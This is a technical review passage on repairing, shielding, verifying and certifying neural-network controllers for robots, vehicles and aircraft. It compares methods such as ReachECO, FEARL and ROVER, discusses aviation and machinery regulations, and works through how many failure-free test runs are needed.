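Changing a network's weights to fix one situation also changes its output in others. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, using a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. They divided its starting states into 2,000 regions. A verifier proved 141 of them safe, and sampling found failures in 896. The other 963 were neither proved safe nor found to fail.

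They then changed the weights at random, mostly keeping changes that improved the vehicle's safety margin in a failing region. A protected version of the method also rejected any change that made a sampled start in a proved region fail. The second task was a car that has to get from a valley to the top of a mountain:

| Task and method | Failing regions repaired | Proved regions that lost their proof | Regions proved afterwards |
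|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, unprotected | 730 of 896 | 9 of 141 | 132 |
| Underwater vehicle, protected | 730 of 896 | None | 173 |
| Mountain car, unprotected | 189 of 523 | 29 of 366 | 485 |
| Mountain car, protected | 123 of 523 | None | 469 |

"Repaired" is a fairly weak claim here, because it means only that the controller succeeds from all 100 starting states sampled in the region. A lost proof may also mean that the verifier could no longer reach a result, not that the vehicle became unsafe.

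Protection did not reduce the number of repairs in the underwater task. In the mountain car task it led to 66 fewer repairs, and the unprotected method ended with more proved regions in total. An engineer who is still developing a car might well prefer the unprotected method's result of 485, but one whose customers already rely on the original 366 proved regions would probably want to keep them all. Ordinary gradient-based retraining with the same protection repaired nothing in either task.

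### Repairing single cells with ReachECO

ReachECO, which Kresse and colleagues presented in November 2026, leaves the trained controller unchanged and adds corrections for particular states. It works on controllers that divide the state space into box-shaped cells and take one fixed action in each. The group's controllers consist of lookup tables, which engineers can train like a neural network and then build as a digital circuit. The verifier can read off the exact action for every cell, so it doesn't have to approximate the controller.

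With the robot above, the procedure would go like this:

1. **Forward analysis.** The tool follows boxes of possible states from one decision to the next. It stops at the box around 0.4 metres, from which the robot hits the obstacle.
2. **Another action.** It looks for a safer action in the failing box. There is none, because the robot is already braking fully.
3. **Backward search.** It goes back one decision, to 0.9 metres, and looks for two safe decisions in a row. That fails too, so it goes back to 1.4 metres and looks for three. Braking there leaves the robot 0.96 metres away at 1.5 m/s, when it needs only 0.56 metres to stop, so the search succeeds.
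4. **Patch.** A solver picks one action for each cell so that every failure found so far has a safe continuation, preferring actions close to the original ones. If two failures need different actions in the same cell, the tool searches further back.
5. **Re-verification.** The forward analysis starts again from the earliest step that the patch affects.

The tool also stores states from which a collision is unavoidable, such as 0.9 metres at 2 m/s. When another run is about to enter one of these states, the tool can start the repair there instead of waiting for the collision and searching back from it.

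ReachECO ends with a proof for a chosen number of steps, or for unlimited time if the reachable set stops growing. Otherwise it returns "unknown". Kresse and colleagues prove that the tool always stops and that, if the model of the system is correct, it never certifies an unsafe controller. They also prove that if some controller with the same cells could pass the same verifier, an exhaustive search would find one. Their experiments try only a limited set of actions, so the tool may return "unknown" because the right action was not in that set.

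The finished patch is a small circuit that detects the repaired cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. It leaves the action unchanged in all other cells.

### How much the repairs changed

The first benchmark was cruise control behind another car. Before repair, five controllers collided in 12% to 33% of sampled runs. After repair, none collided, and the proofs hold for unlimited time. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, and avoiding the penalty of 2,000 for each collision accounts for only about a third of that rise, so safety and performance didn't conflict here. The benchmark is not very realistic, since it lets the car brake at 100 m/s², about ten times what a real car can do.

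Kresse and colleagues compared the patches with retraining. Some methods knew every state from which a crash is unavoidable, while others knew only what counts as a collision. In the last column, full braking counts as 1:

| Method | Known in advance | Certified | Time | States with a changed action | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Unavoidable crashes | Yes | 2 s | 8% | 0.036 |
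| ReachECO, trying only full braking | Collisions | Yes | 19 s | 13% | 0.057 |
| Retraining the same controllers | Unavoidable crashes | Yes | 25 s | 97% | 0.324 |
| Retraining a ReLU network | Unavoidable crashes | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% | 0.036 |
| Retraining a ReLU network | Collisions | No | 47 s | 41% | 0.151 |

Retraining can produce a certified controller if the engineer keeps adding counterexamples, but the result is largely a new controller. The ReLU network in the fourth row changed by the same average amount as the controllers in the first row, but over six times as many states. An existing patching method for ReLU networks changed the network's output in only 1.2% of states, but the verifier could not handle the patched network.

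The docking benchmark covers a larger starting area than the yearly competition's version, which no tool fully certified in 2025. The analysis ran for more than 850 decisions, until every possible run had docked. Of three controllers, one needed no changes, one needed 5 new cells and one needed 3,309. Certifying each took 15 to 65 minutes.

Those 3,309 cells are less than 0.001% of the total, but that figure understates the repair because the spacecraft never visits most of the other cells. Before the repair, 24% of that controller's sampled runs from the starting area were unsafe, so the patch must have altered at least roughly that share of runs. The controller's reward hardly changed.

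On the third benchmark, a car drove between obstacles without a single failure in 1,000 sampled runs, yet the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the car then passed verification. Sampled runs almost never enter some of these cells. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the verifier's estimate may have been too coarse. Kresse and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Even if the patch was unnecessary, changing 39 cells is a small drawback for an engineer who needs a certificate.

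The main limitation is that the three systems are small, with at most four state variables each. An engineer with an ordinary neural network would also have to train a new controller made of cells. Deep backward searches are slow. On a smaller cruise-control problem, repair took 163 seconds when the tool did not store hopeless states, 29 seconds when it did, and 3 seconds when it started with all of them stored.

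### Overriding actions at run time

A shield leaves the controller unchanged and checks each action before the machine carries it out. If the action would break a rule, the shield substitutes one that doesn't. Kresse and colleagues describe their patched controllers as closely related to shields, with all the overrides worked out in advance.

In the two-dimensional world, Corsi and colleagues found that a shield that checked every action eliminated all collisions but made the five networks take 31 to 40 times as long to compute their actions. The shield overrode 5% to 11% of actions, but the networks' collision rates without it were only 0.2% to 0.6%, so most of the overridden actions would not have led to a crash in that run.

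Verification-guided shielding runs the shield only on inputs for which the network has not been proved safe. First, the sampling tool ε-ProVe divides the input space into regions that look safe and regions that don't. Marabou then tries to prove that each region that looks safe is safe, and any region with a counterexample moves to the unsafe list. That list can contain about 60,000 small regions, too many to search at every step, so a clustering algorithm merges them into fewer, larger ones. Merging adds some safe inputs to the list, which slows the program but doesn't make it less safe. While the robot runs, the program calls the shield only when an input falls in a listed region.

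Verification before deployment took about two hours per network. The shield then ran on 29% to 45% of steps, and computing took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. For a navigating robot, the same method cut the slowdown from a factor of about 4.5 to between 1.5 and 3.6. The shield ran on less than 4% of steps for three of the five robot networks and on more than half for the other two. The robot results rely on sampling alone, without proofs, so the shield may stay off in regions that contain a few unsafe inputs.

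Overrides can also disrupt the task, because frequent switching between a learned controller and a safety controller reduces performance, as Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*. They proposed using the safety controller's interventions to retrain the network until it rarely needs them. Given Lu and colleagues' results, an engineer should re-verify any network retrained this way.

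Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the disruption on a navigating robot. Their collision rules use the robot's width and the length of its next step to work out how far it may turn or drive. An additional rule stops the robot from repeating an action in the same place within a set number of steps. They tried these rules on a well-trained network and on the same network without its lidar readings:

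| Shield | Trained network: success, collisions | Network without lidar: success, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87%, 3% | 22%, 78% |
| Collision rules | 87%, 0% | 40%, 0% |
| Collision and loop rules | 90%, 0% | 47%, 1% |
| Both, choosing a safe action close to the original | 92%, 0% | 69%, 1% |

With only the collision rules, the trained network's crashes became timeouts, in which the robot moved back and forth until the run ended. Adding the loop rule and choosing a better replacement action turned some of these timeouts into successes, so the broader set of rules was better for the task. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining 1% of collisions to obstacles that the lidar beams missed.

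### FEARL, a small safety module behind a large model

Verification-guided shielding needs a network small enough to verify, which rules out the large models that let a robot follow written instructions. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* introduced a system called FEARL in June 2026 that avoids this limitation by splitting the controller in two. The large model turns the camera image and the instruction into a list of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units combines this list with the safety sensors' readings and picks the action.

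The engineer verifies only the small network, but for every possible list, so in the certified region the robot obeys the rules even if the large model mistakes a wall for a doorway. The certificate, which comes from ε-ProVe, is statistical, with a target of 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. The shield doesn't act in that region, so it can't catch an unsafe action there.

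The paper tests FEARL on a simple two-dimensional playground, on a wheeled robot indoors and on a four-legged robot outdoors. One indoor version uses SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, which is a model trained to turn images and instructions into robot actions. These are the results in simulation:

| Task | Certified volume | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield | Steps overridden |
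|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% and 71.3% | 1.3% and 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% and 68.2% | 2.7% and 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% and 87.2% | 1.6% and 0% | 0.74% |

The shield removed every violation. In three of the four tasks, the success rate fell little or not at all, but the SmolVLA robot's fell by 11.9 percentage points, although the shield changed only about one step in ninety. The prevented violations can't explain this drop, because runs with a collision had already failed without the shield. If the test runs were comparable, at least 11.9% of runs must have succeeded without the shield and failed with it.

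A few overrides may have put the robot in situations it had rarely met in training, where the network then got stuck without further overrides. This explanation is likelier than an endless cycle of the network and shield countering each other, which would probably have produced an override rate above 1.13%. Either way, the override rate is a poor measure of how much a shield disrupts the task.

On a physical robot in a small room, a version without the overhead camera image succeeded in 61.1% of 18 runs both with and without the shield. The shield reduced collisions from 27.8% of runs to none. Like Kim and colleagues' collision rules, it seems to have made runs that would have crashed end short of the goal instead. It intervened on 7.8% of steps, far more often than in any of the simulations.

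For this robot, ε-ProVe drew only 100 samples from each piece of the input space instead of 3,500. The paper still reports with 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of inputs in the certified region are unsafe. But a piece that is 0.5% unsafe passes a 100-sample test about 61% of the time, since 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. The evidence for the real robot's certified region is therefore weaker than stated, and 18 runs without a collision add little to it.

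### What certified volume implies about lost performance

The paper argues that a large certified region limits how much performance the shield can cost, and proves this bound:

shielded return ≥ original return − T · d · μ · R

Here T is the number of steps in a run, μ is the uncertified share of the input space, and R is the maximum return. The factor d compares the time the robot spends in the most-visited part of the input space with the time it would spend there if it visited every part equally. It is 1 if the two are equal and larger otherwise.

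In the playground, T is 500 and μ is 0.6%, so the permitted loss is at least 500 · 0.006 = 3 times the maximum return. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the bound guarantees only that the success rate won't fall from 100% to below −200%. The other tasks fare worse:

| Task | Steps | Uncertified volume | Smallest loss the bound permits | Measured loss of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 500 | 0.6% | 3 times the maximum return | None |
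| Indoor, custom model | 500 | 21.1% | 106 times | 1.8 points |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 500 | 8.8% | 44 times | 11.9 points |
| Outdoor | 40 | 17.3% | 7 times | 2.4 points |

The bound is valid for returns between 0 and R, but it doesn't explain why the losses were small. It also ranks the indoor versions incorrectly, since the custom model has the larger uncertified region but lost much less. The real value of d is probably far above 1, because a robot encounters only a tiny part of all possible sensor readings and context numbers. Even with d = 1, the uncertified volume would have to be below 0.02% to keep the permitted loss below 10% of the maximum return over 500 steps.

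The share of steps that ordinary runs spend in the uncertified region would be a more useful number, and an engineer can measure it directly. The SmolVLA result suggests measuring the shielded success rate as well.

### Narrow and broad rules for a shield

None of these experiments runs a narrow shield and a broad one on the same controller, but the braking robot shows how they differ. A narrow shield applies the rule "brake when an obstacle is within 0.5 metres". A broad one brakes whenever the robot could no longer stop in time after coasting for another quarter of a second:

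| Speed | Narrow shield brakes within | Broad shield brakes within | Effect of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.19 m | Brakes earlier than necessary |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | Stops just in time |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | Crashes |

The narrow shield intervenes more than the broad one at low speed, where it would keep the robot from pulling up to a charger on a wall, and less at high speed, where it misses the crash. A narrow rule therefore doesn't always interfere less. The broad shield requires data on the robot's speed and brakes, and it fails if the floor is wetter than modeled.

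For the docking repairs, Kresse and colleagues estimated that a simple patch correcting every cell from which the spacecraft could break the speed limit in one step would need at least 87,000 to 120,000 additional lookup tables. The ReachECO patches needed between none and about 6,400. The simple patch would apply wherever the spacecraft starts, while ReachECO's proof covers only runs from the chosen starting area. But a one-step rule would not always have been enough, because in 21 cases ReachECO had to look two decisions ahead.

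Narrow rules can also leave the shield with no permitted action. FEARL's indoor rules forbid every action in front of a close flat wall, and also when the three outermost beams on each side all read at most 0.2 metres, even if the way ahead is clear. The outdoor rules never restrict turning, so the outdoor shield always has a permitted action.

Tests can easily miss such conflicts. Kim and colleagues tested nine versions of their loop rule in 500 runs each. The version that remembered 100 steps and distinguished 30 kinds of action never ran out of permitted actions. But an offline check, which searches all possible readings and memories, found situations where it would, probably because a robot stuck in one place could use up all 30 kinds of action within the 100 steps it remembers. Kim and colleagues call a shield "realizable" if it passes this check. An engineer whose shield fails can change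 the rules or give the robot another action, such as stopping.

A realizable shield can still lead to a crash if its rules are too narrow. The narrow shield above is realizable because it always permits braking, but the robot at 2 m/s still crashes. A broad shield built on an invariant prevents this as long as the robot starts inside the invariant and the model is accurate. If an obstacle appears 0.9 metres ahead of a robot moving at 2 m/s, the robot is already outside the invariant, and every action ends in a collision. Braking at once still reduces the impact speed to 0.6 m/s, compared with about 1.5 m/s if the robot waits until the obstacle is 0.4 metres away. A shield that only sorts actions into safe and unsafe cannot rank braking above the other actions here, so the engineer has to specify a fallback separately.

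## Using proofs and tests in certification

Before a robot or aircraft goes into service, someone must judge whether the whole system is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers support that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The safety case usually starts from a hazard log, which lists everything known that could go wrong. For each hazard, it gives a requirement that controls the hazard, a formal property that expresses the requirement, the proof, the assumptions behind the proof, and the residual risk.

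### A hazard property and a general specification in a safety case

Suppose the hazard is that a delivery robot hits an obstacle. An engineer could address it with the lidar rule of Marchesini and colleagues, or with the invariant that always leaves the braking robot enough room to stop:

| Part of the safety case | Lidar rule | Stopping-distance invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot drives into an obstacle just ahead | The robot hits a stationary obstacle |
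| Requirement | Do not drive forward without room to turn away | Always be able to stop in time |
| Property | If the front reading is at most 0.05, the action is not "forward" | The space left after an emergency stop never falls below zero |
| Proof | Covers the network, for one decision | Covers the network and a model of the robot, for unlimited time |
| Main assumptions | The threshold is right and the lidar reads correctly | The brakes, decision times and lidar are as good as the model assumes |
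| Residual risk | Collisions that no rule in the log covers | Wet floors, glass doors, people walking towards the robot |

The lidar rule is easier to audit because it matches one line in the hazard log, and an assessor can compare that line directly with the rule and the verifier's result. But the safety case needs a separate argument that the log is complete. One check that takes little effort is to run the verified network in a simulator and examine every collision. Since the network has been proved to satisfy its rules, a collision points to a missing hazard, a badly chosen threshold or a sensor reading that missed the obstacle. A simulation without collisions is weaker evidence, because the simulator may leave out the same hazards as the log.

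With the invariant, the engineer doesn't have to list the ways to hit a stationary obstacle, but does have to show that the model is right. In *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) sort the assumptions behind a learning system into four groups: the operating environment, the other components, the data and the learning algorithm. They warn that a false assumption can invalidate the whole verification. A proof about a finished network avoids some of these assumptions because it holds for every input in the precondition, whether or not the training data resembled the building where the robot works. The assumptions about the building's floors and the robot's brakes remain, and each needs its own evidence.

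Verifying a general specification doesn't remove the need for a hazard log. A proof that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle doesn't rule out that it could fall down the stairs or block a fire exit.

### From the trained network to the installed one

Verifiers usually check the trained network, but engineers change it before installation. They convert it to another format and may switch it to simpler arithmetic so that it runs on a small processor. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, asks applicants to show that the properties they rely on still hold after these changes. It expects this to require specific verification methods, and its 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives formal methods as the example.

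A proof with some margin can still hold after the conversion. If the conversion changes each action's score by at most 0.01, one action's lead over another can shrink by at most 0.02. So if the verifier has proved that some other action always scores more than 0.02 above "forward", the installed network also never chooses "forward". Without such a proof, the engineer has to verify the installed version directly, with a tool that models its rounding.

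The verifier can also be wrong. In a conference overview, EASA (2026) states that an AI-based tool used by aviation companies may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but does need it if a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output. The same reasoning applies to verifiers. An engineer can easily check a counterexample, but has to trust a "proved" result unless the verifier also produces a proof that a separate program can check.

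### What aviation guidance covers

European guidance has been slow to cover the controllers in this field because most of them are trained by reinforcement learning. The first documents concentrated on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data.

EASA (2026) asked for comments on a third issue of its concept paper, which extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no human present. EASA has also proposed rules in response to the EU's AI Act, in the form of detailed specifications (NPA 2025-07). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these leave reinforcement learning for a later extension.

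Industry is writing its own standard. SAE International and EUROCAE's committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a draft that also leaves reinforcement learning for a second edition.

| Document | Status | Learning methods covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Early guidance from March 2024, not binding | Supervised and unsupervised |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed in June 2026, comments closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning |
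| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Draft in August 2025, with publication then planned for June 2026 | Supervised, with no learning after deployment |

EUROCAE, the European half of the industry committee, lists a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE also limits how critical the network's role can be. Aviation software levels run from A, for failures that could destroy the aircraft, to E, for failures with no effect on safety, and the draft covers nothing more critical than level C. The ACAS Xu networks learned to imitate an existing table of advisories, so their training method is probably within scope, but a failure to avoid a collision may well be too serious for level C.

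These documents give formal proof limited credit. For robustness in bad conditions such as fog, EASA calls formal methods "promising" but says they seem limited to local evaluations. That is fair for work on large image networks but understates what verifiers can do with small controllers, where one query can cover a twentieth of the input space, as with the lidar rule. EASA also suggests using optimisation tools to find inputs that fool a network and adding them to the training data. It still calls for tests of every requirement on the installed component, so a proof can't replace testing. The 2026 overview lists robustness testing among the evidence it calls for and doesn't mention formal proof.

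### A trial run on a real component

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a joint project with the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace. The project's report came out in April 2023. The partners used formal and statistical methods to check an industrial network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. The checks covered the quality of the data, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended.

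They concluded that formal methods can help meet several of EASA's main certification objectives, but that the tools need to scale better. The partners weren't entirely neutral, since Collins Aerospace (2023) listed among its goals "positioning Collins as a tech leader" in the area. A bearing estimator is an easier case than a controller, because its output doesn't affect its own next input and a wrong estimate doesn't steer anything. The exercise therefore shows that an applicant can use targeted proofs, which cover the network alone, but it didn't test the closed loop.

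For a later research project, EASA chose a test case closer to control, drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu. The project's other two test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection for maintenance.

In the United States too, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

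### Road vehicles and machinery

The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification on safety and artificial intelligence. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component and argue, with evidence, that the component meets them. A proved hazard property fits this format well because each one supports a single requirement.

The EU's machinery regulation, 2023/1230, adopted with a start date of January 2027, includes a requirement that is closer to a general specification. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space. Proving this for a mobile robot would take an invariant or another closed-loop argument. A list of narrow rules might not be enough, since the four-legged robot's ten boundary rules left a gap.

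The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning. It is less clear how this applies to a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory, since its behaviour no longer evolves.

### Certifying a monitor instead of the network

Run-time assurance avoids much of the problem by making safety depend on something simpler than the network. Like a shield, a monitor switches control to a backup when the system is about to break a rule. Van Wesel and Goodloe describe monitoring and verifying the learning system itself as the two main approaches to assurance. Their examples of rules that suit a monitor are staying at least 10 metres behind the car in front, and keeping aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically and 5 nautical miles apart horizontally.

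For the braking robot, the monitor only has to evaluate the stopping-distance formula, and the backup applies the brakes. Both are short conventional programs that engineers can certify by established methods. The safety case then needs no proof about the network, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the safety proof. This could also help with the limit at level C, because aviation practice generally lets a component meet a lower level if an independent one contains its failures. The monitor and backup could meet the higher level while the network meets the lower one.

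Handing control to a backup only works if the monitor and the network don't fail for the same reason, such as a lidar that misses a glass door. The backup also has to be safe from every state in which it might take over. Braking works for a robot on a flat floor, but an aircraft can't just stop in flight.

Some requirements don't suit a monitor. Van Wesel and Goodloe give the example "do not behave erratically", which is hard to turn into a rule.

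### Searching for failures when a proof is out of reach

Many controllers are too large to verify, or run in simulators that no verifier can analyse. Engineers can still search these controllers for failures. This is called falsification, and it requires only a simulator and a number that measures how badly a run breaks the specification. A broad specification is usually no harder to test this way than a narrow one, and may be easier to falsify because there are more ways to break it.

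*Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. In one example, a car with a simple hand-written controller approaches an obstacle 5 metres away at 3 m/s. At each of 100 time steps, the sensor may place the obstacle anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5 metres along the road. A test is a list of 100 sensor readings, and its score is the smallest gap between the car and the obstacle. A negative score means a collision.

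A statistical model predicts the score of any list of readings and how uncertain that prediction is. The search picks the list with the lowest plausible score, simulates it, updates the model and repeats. On average, the worst of 250 simulations took the car about 1.4 centimetres past the obstacle, compared with 0.7 centimetres for the worst of 250 random tests.

The guided search's advantage over random tests was larger for learned controllers. For a network that drives a car up a hill, the worst score averaged −0.54 with the guided search and −0.04 with random tests. For a network that moves a robot arm, 200 random tests found no failures in three of ten repeats, while the guided search consistently found more failures.

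How the engineer represents the specification also affects how many failures the search finds. Many specifications combine several measurements with "and" and "or", which puts sharp corners in the score. Ghosh and colleagues therefore model each measurement separately and then combine the predictions. When they modelled the combined score directly for one of the hill-climbing networks, the search found fewer failures than random testing.

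If the lowest plausible score is above zero for every possible test, Ghosh and colleagues can guarantee with a chosen probability that no failure exists. But this guarantee requires the engineer to know in advance how sharply scores can change between similar tests. Nobody knows this for a black-box controller, and a network that switches abruptly from "turn" to "forward" could exceed the assumed limit. In practice, a search that finds no failures increases confidence but doesn't prove that none exist.

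### Checking a simplified copy of the controller

A model checker is a program that explores every path through a finite set of states. It can't directly handle a neural controller with continuous inputs, so Le, Shefin and colleagues build a simplified model of the controller's behavior in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (2025). They group the states from recorded runs into clusters and count how often the controller moves from one cluster to another. The model checker then looks for paths to clusters that a second trained network rates as risky. Finally, a guided search starts from the riskiest recorded states and moves towards situations that the recordings rarely cover.

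Le and colleagues tested this on two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on simulated insulin dosing. The model checker found between 5 and 11 violations per task. On the navigation tasks, the search found many more, even after the group added a shield:

| Task | Search, no shield | Model checker, with shield | Search, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 94 | 0 | 63 |
| Navigation2 | 86 | 0 | 57 |

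An engineer who used only the model checker would have concluded that the shield had solved the problem. The checker's result was correct for the simplified copy, but the copy often didn't match the controller. The copy's actions agreed with the controller's in 83% of clusters in Navigation2, 51% in Maze and 37% in insulin dosing. With cruder clustering, the checker found two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other tasks.

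The search counts a violation whenever the second network's risk estimate passes a threshold, whether or not the robot hits anything. It also alters states directly, so it may flag some that the robot could never reach. An engineer should replay each violation from a realistic starting state before trying to fix it.

Le and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability of missing a violation. The proof assumes that any unsafe run either appears in the simplified copy or starts in a state marked as high-risk. But they warn elsewhere that the copy may leave out critical transitions, so the guarantee largely assumes away the problem the search was meant to solve.

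This shield also differs from a simple monitor because its risk estimate and backup controller are both learned. A certifier would therefore have to ask the same questions about them as about the original network.

### ROVER and black-box certification

A regulator may have no access to the network, only to recordings of what the robot does. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for this situation. The regulator writes rules in signal temporal logic, scores recorded runs against them, and weights each rule by its importance. The designer uses the scores to change the training reward, retrains the controller and submits it again.

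They tried the procedure on a controller for the video game *Mario Kart* and on one that steers a simulated TurtleBot3 towards random goals, with three rules for each. In the last column of this table, more negative numbers are worse, and the scales differ from rule to rule:

| Rule | Runs that passed, before | Runs that passed, after | Worst score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% | −12 and −10 |
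| Game: after leaving the track, return within 60 steps | 8% | 99% | −19 and −19 |
| Game: after starting a sharp turn, do not accelerate until nearly straight | 87% | 95% | −2.14 and −2.14 |
| Robot: after a sharp turn, turn gently within 50 steps and for at least 5 | 9% | 36% | −0.03 and −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% | −1.66 and −0.88 |
| Robot: on coming within 0.5 metres of an obstacle, move away within 50 steps | 45% | 67% | −0.23 and −0.22 |

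Pass rates rose for all six rules, by an average of 39.5 percentage points. The abstract gives an average of 43.8 because the paper in one place reports the improvement on the robot's turning rule as 53 points. The paper's own pass rates for that rule, 9% and 36%, are 27 points apart.

The worst failures hardly improved for most rules. The game controller that stayed on the track in 99% of runs failed as badly as before in the other 1%. A certifier may care more about those failures than about average performance.

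It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the regulator's feedback. Sakano and colleagues describe the first robot controller as under-trained. They trained the second for a few hundred more episodes, but didn't train a controller for the same extra time with the old reward. Neither of the two changes to the robot's reward was aimed at punctuality, yet it tripled, so the extra training probably explains part of the gain. For the game, the new reward formula leaves out lap time and the paper reports no lap times, so the safer driver may simply be slower.

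The choice of rules matters as much here as in a proof. None of the robot's three rules forbids a collision outright. One covers task completion, which is unusual for a safety check but easy to include when the evidence is a recording. The retrained robot reached its goal in 87 of 100 plotted runs but met the 800-step deadline in only 54%, so a certifier who checked only whether it arrived would have judged it much more favourably.

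The group also ran both controllers on a physical TurtleBot, in an area a quarter of the size and at half the speed. The second controller took a visibly smoother path. The abstract reports a 27% improvement in smooth navigation on the physical robot, but this matches the simulated figures, and the account of the physical trial includes no pass rates.

ROVER calls its method verification, but the method isn't designed to cover rare situations. Its results are therefore test results, and their strength as evidence depends on the number of runs.

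### How many runs without a failure are enough?

If a robot collides in a share p of all runs, the probability of n runs in a row without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a tester can rule out every p for which this probability is below 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a collision | Highest collision rate still compatible |
|---|---|
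| 18 | 15% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The first row applies to the physical robot with FEARL's safety module, which had no collisions in 18 shielded runs. At 5 minutes per run, the runs in the last row would take one robot almost three years of continuous operation. One collision during those runs would raise the number required to about 474,000. With one failure in 100 runs, as in ROVER's track rule, the true failure rate could still be 4.7%.

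These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real operation. Suppose the floor is wet in one run out of a thousand, and the robot always crashes on a wet floor. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 test runs include no wet floor. The test count also applies to only one version of the controller, so an engineer who retrains it has to start testing again.

Simulation makes 300,000 runs feasible, but the failure rate in a simulator can differ from the rate in physical use. The robot that He and colleagues tested collided far more often in physical runs than in simulated ones. An average can also hide a systematic fault, like the one Bak and Tran found in the ACAS Xu networks.

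A proof can make physical testing much more efficient. If the braking robot is provably safe whenever its brakes deliver at least 2 m/s², testers can assess the risk from weak brakes by measuring deceleration in every run instead of waiting for rare collisions. If 1,000 stops average 2.6 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1, the assumed value is six standard deviations below the average. That is good evidence that the brakes are strong enough on the floors tested. It doesn't cover wet floors, so testers have to measure braking on those too.
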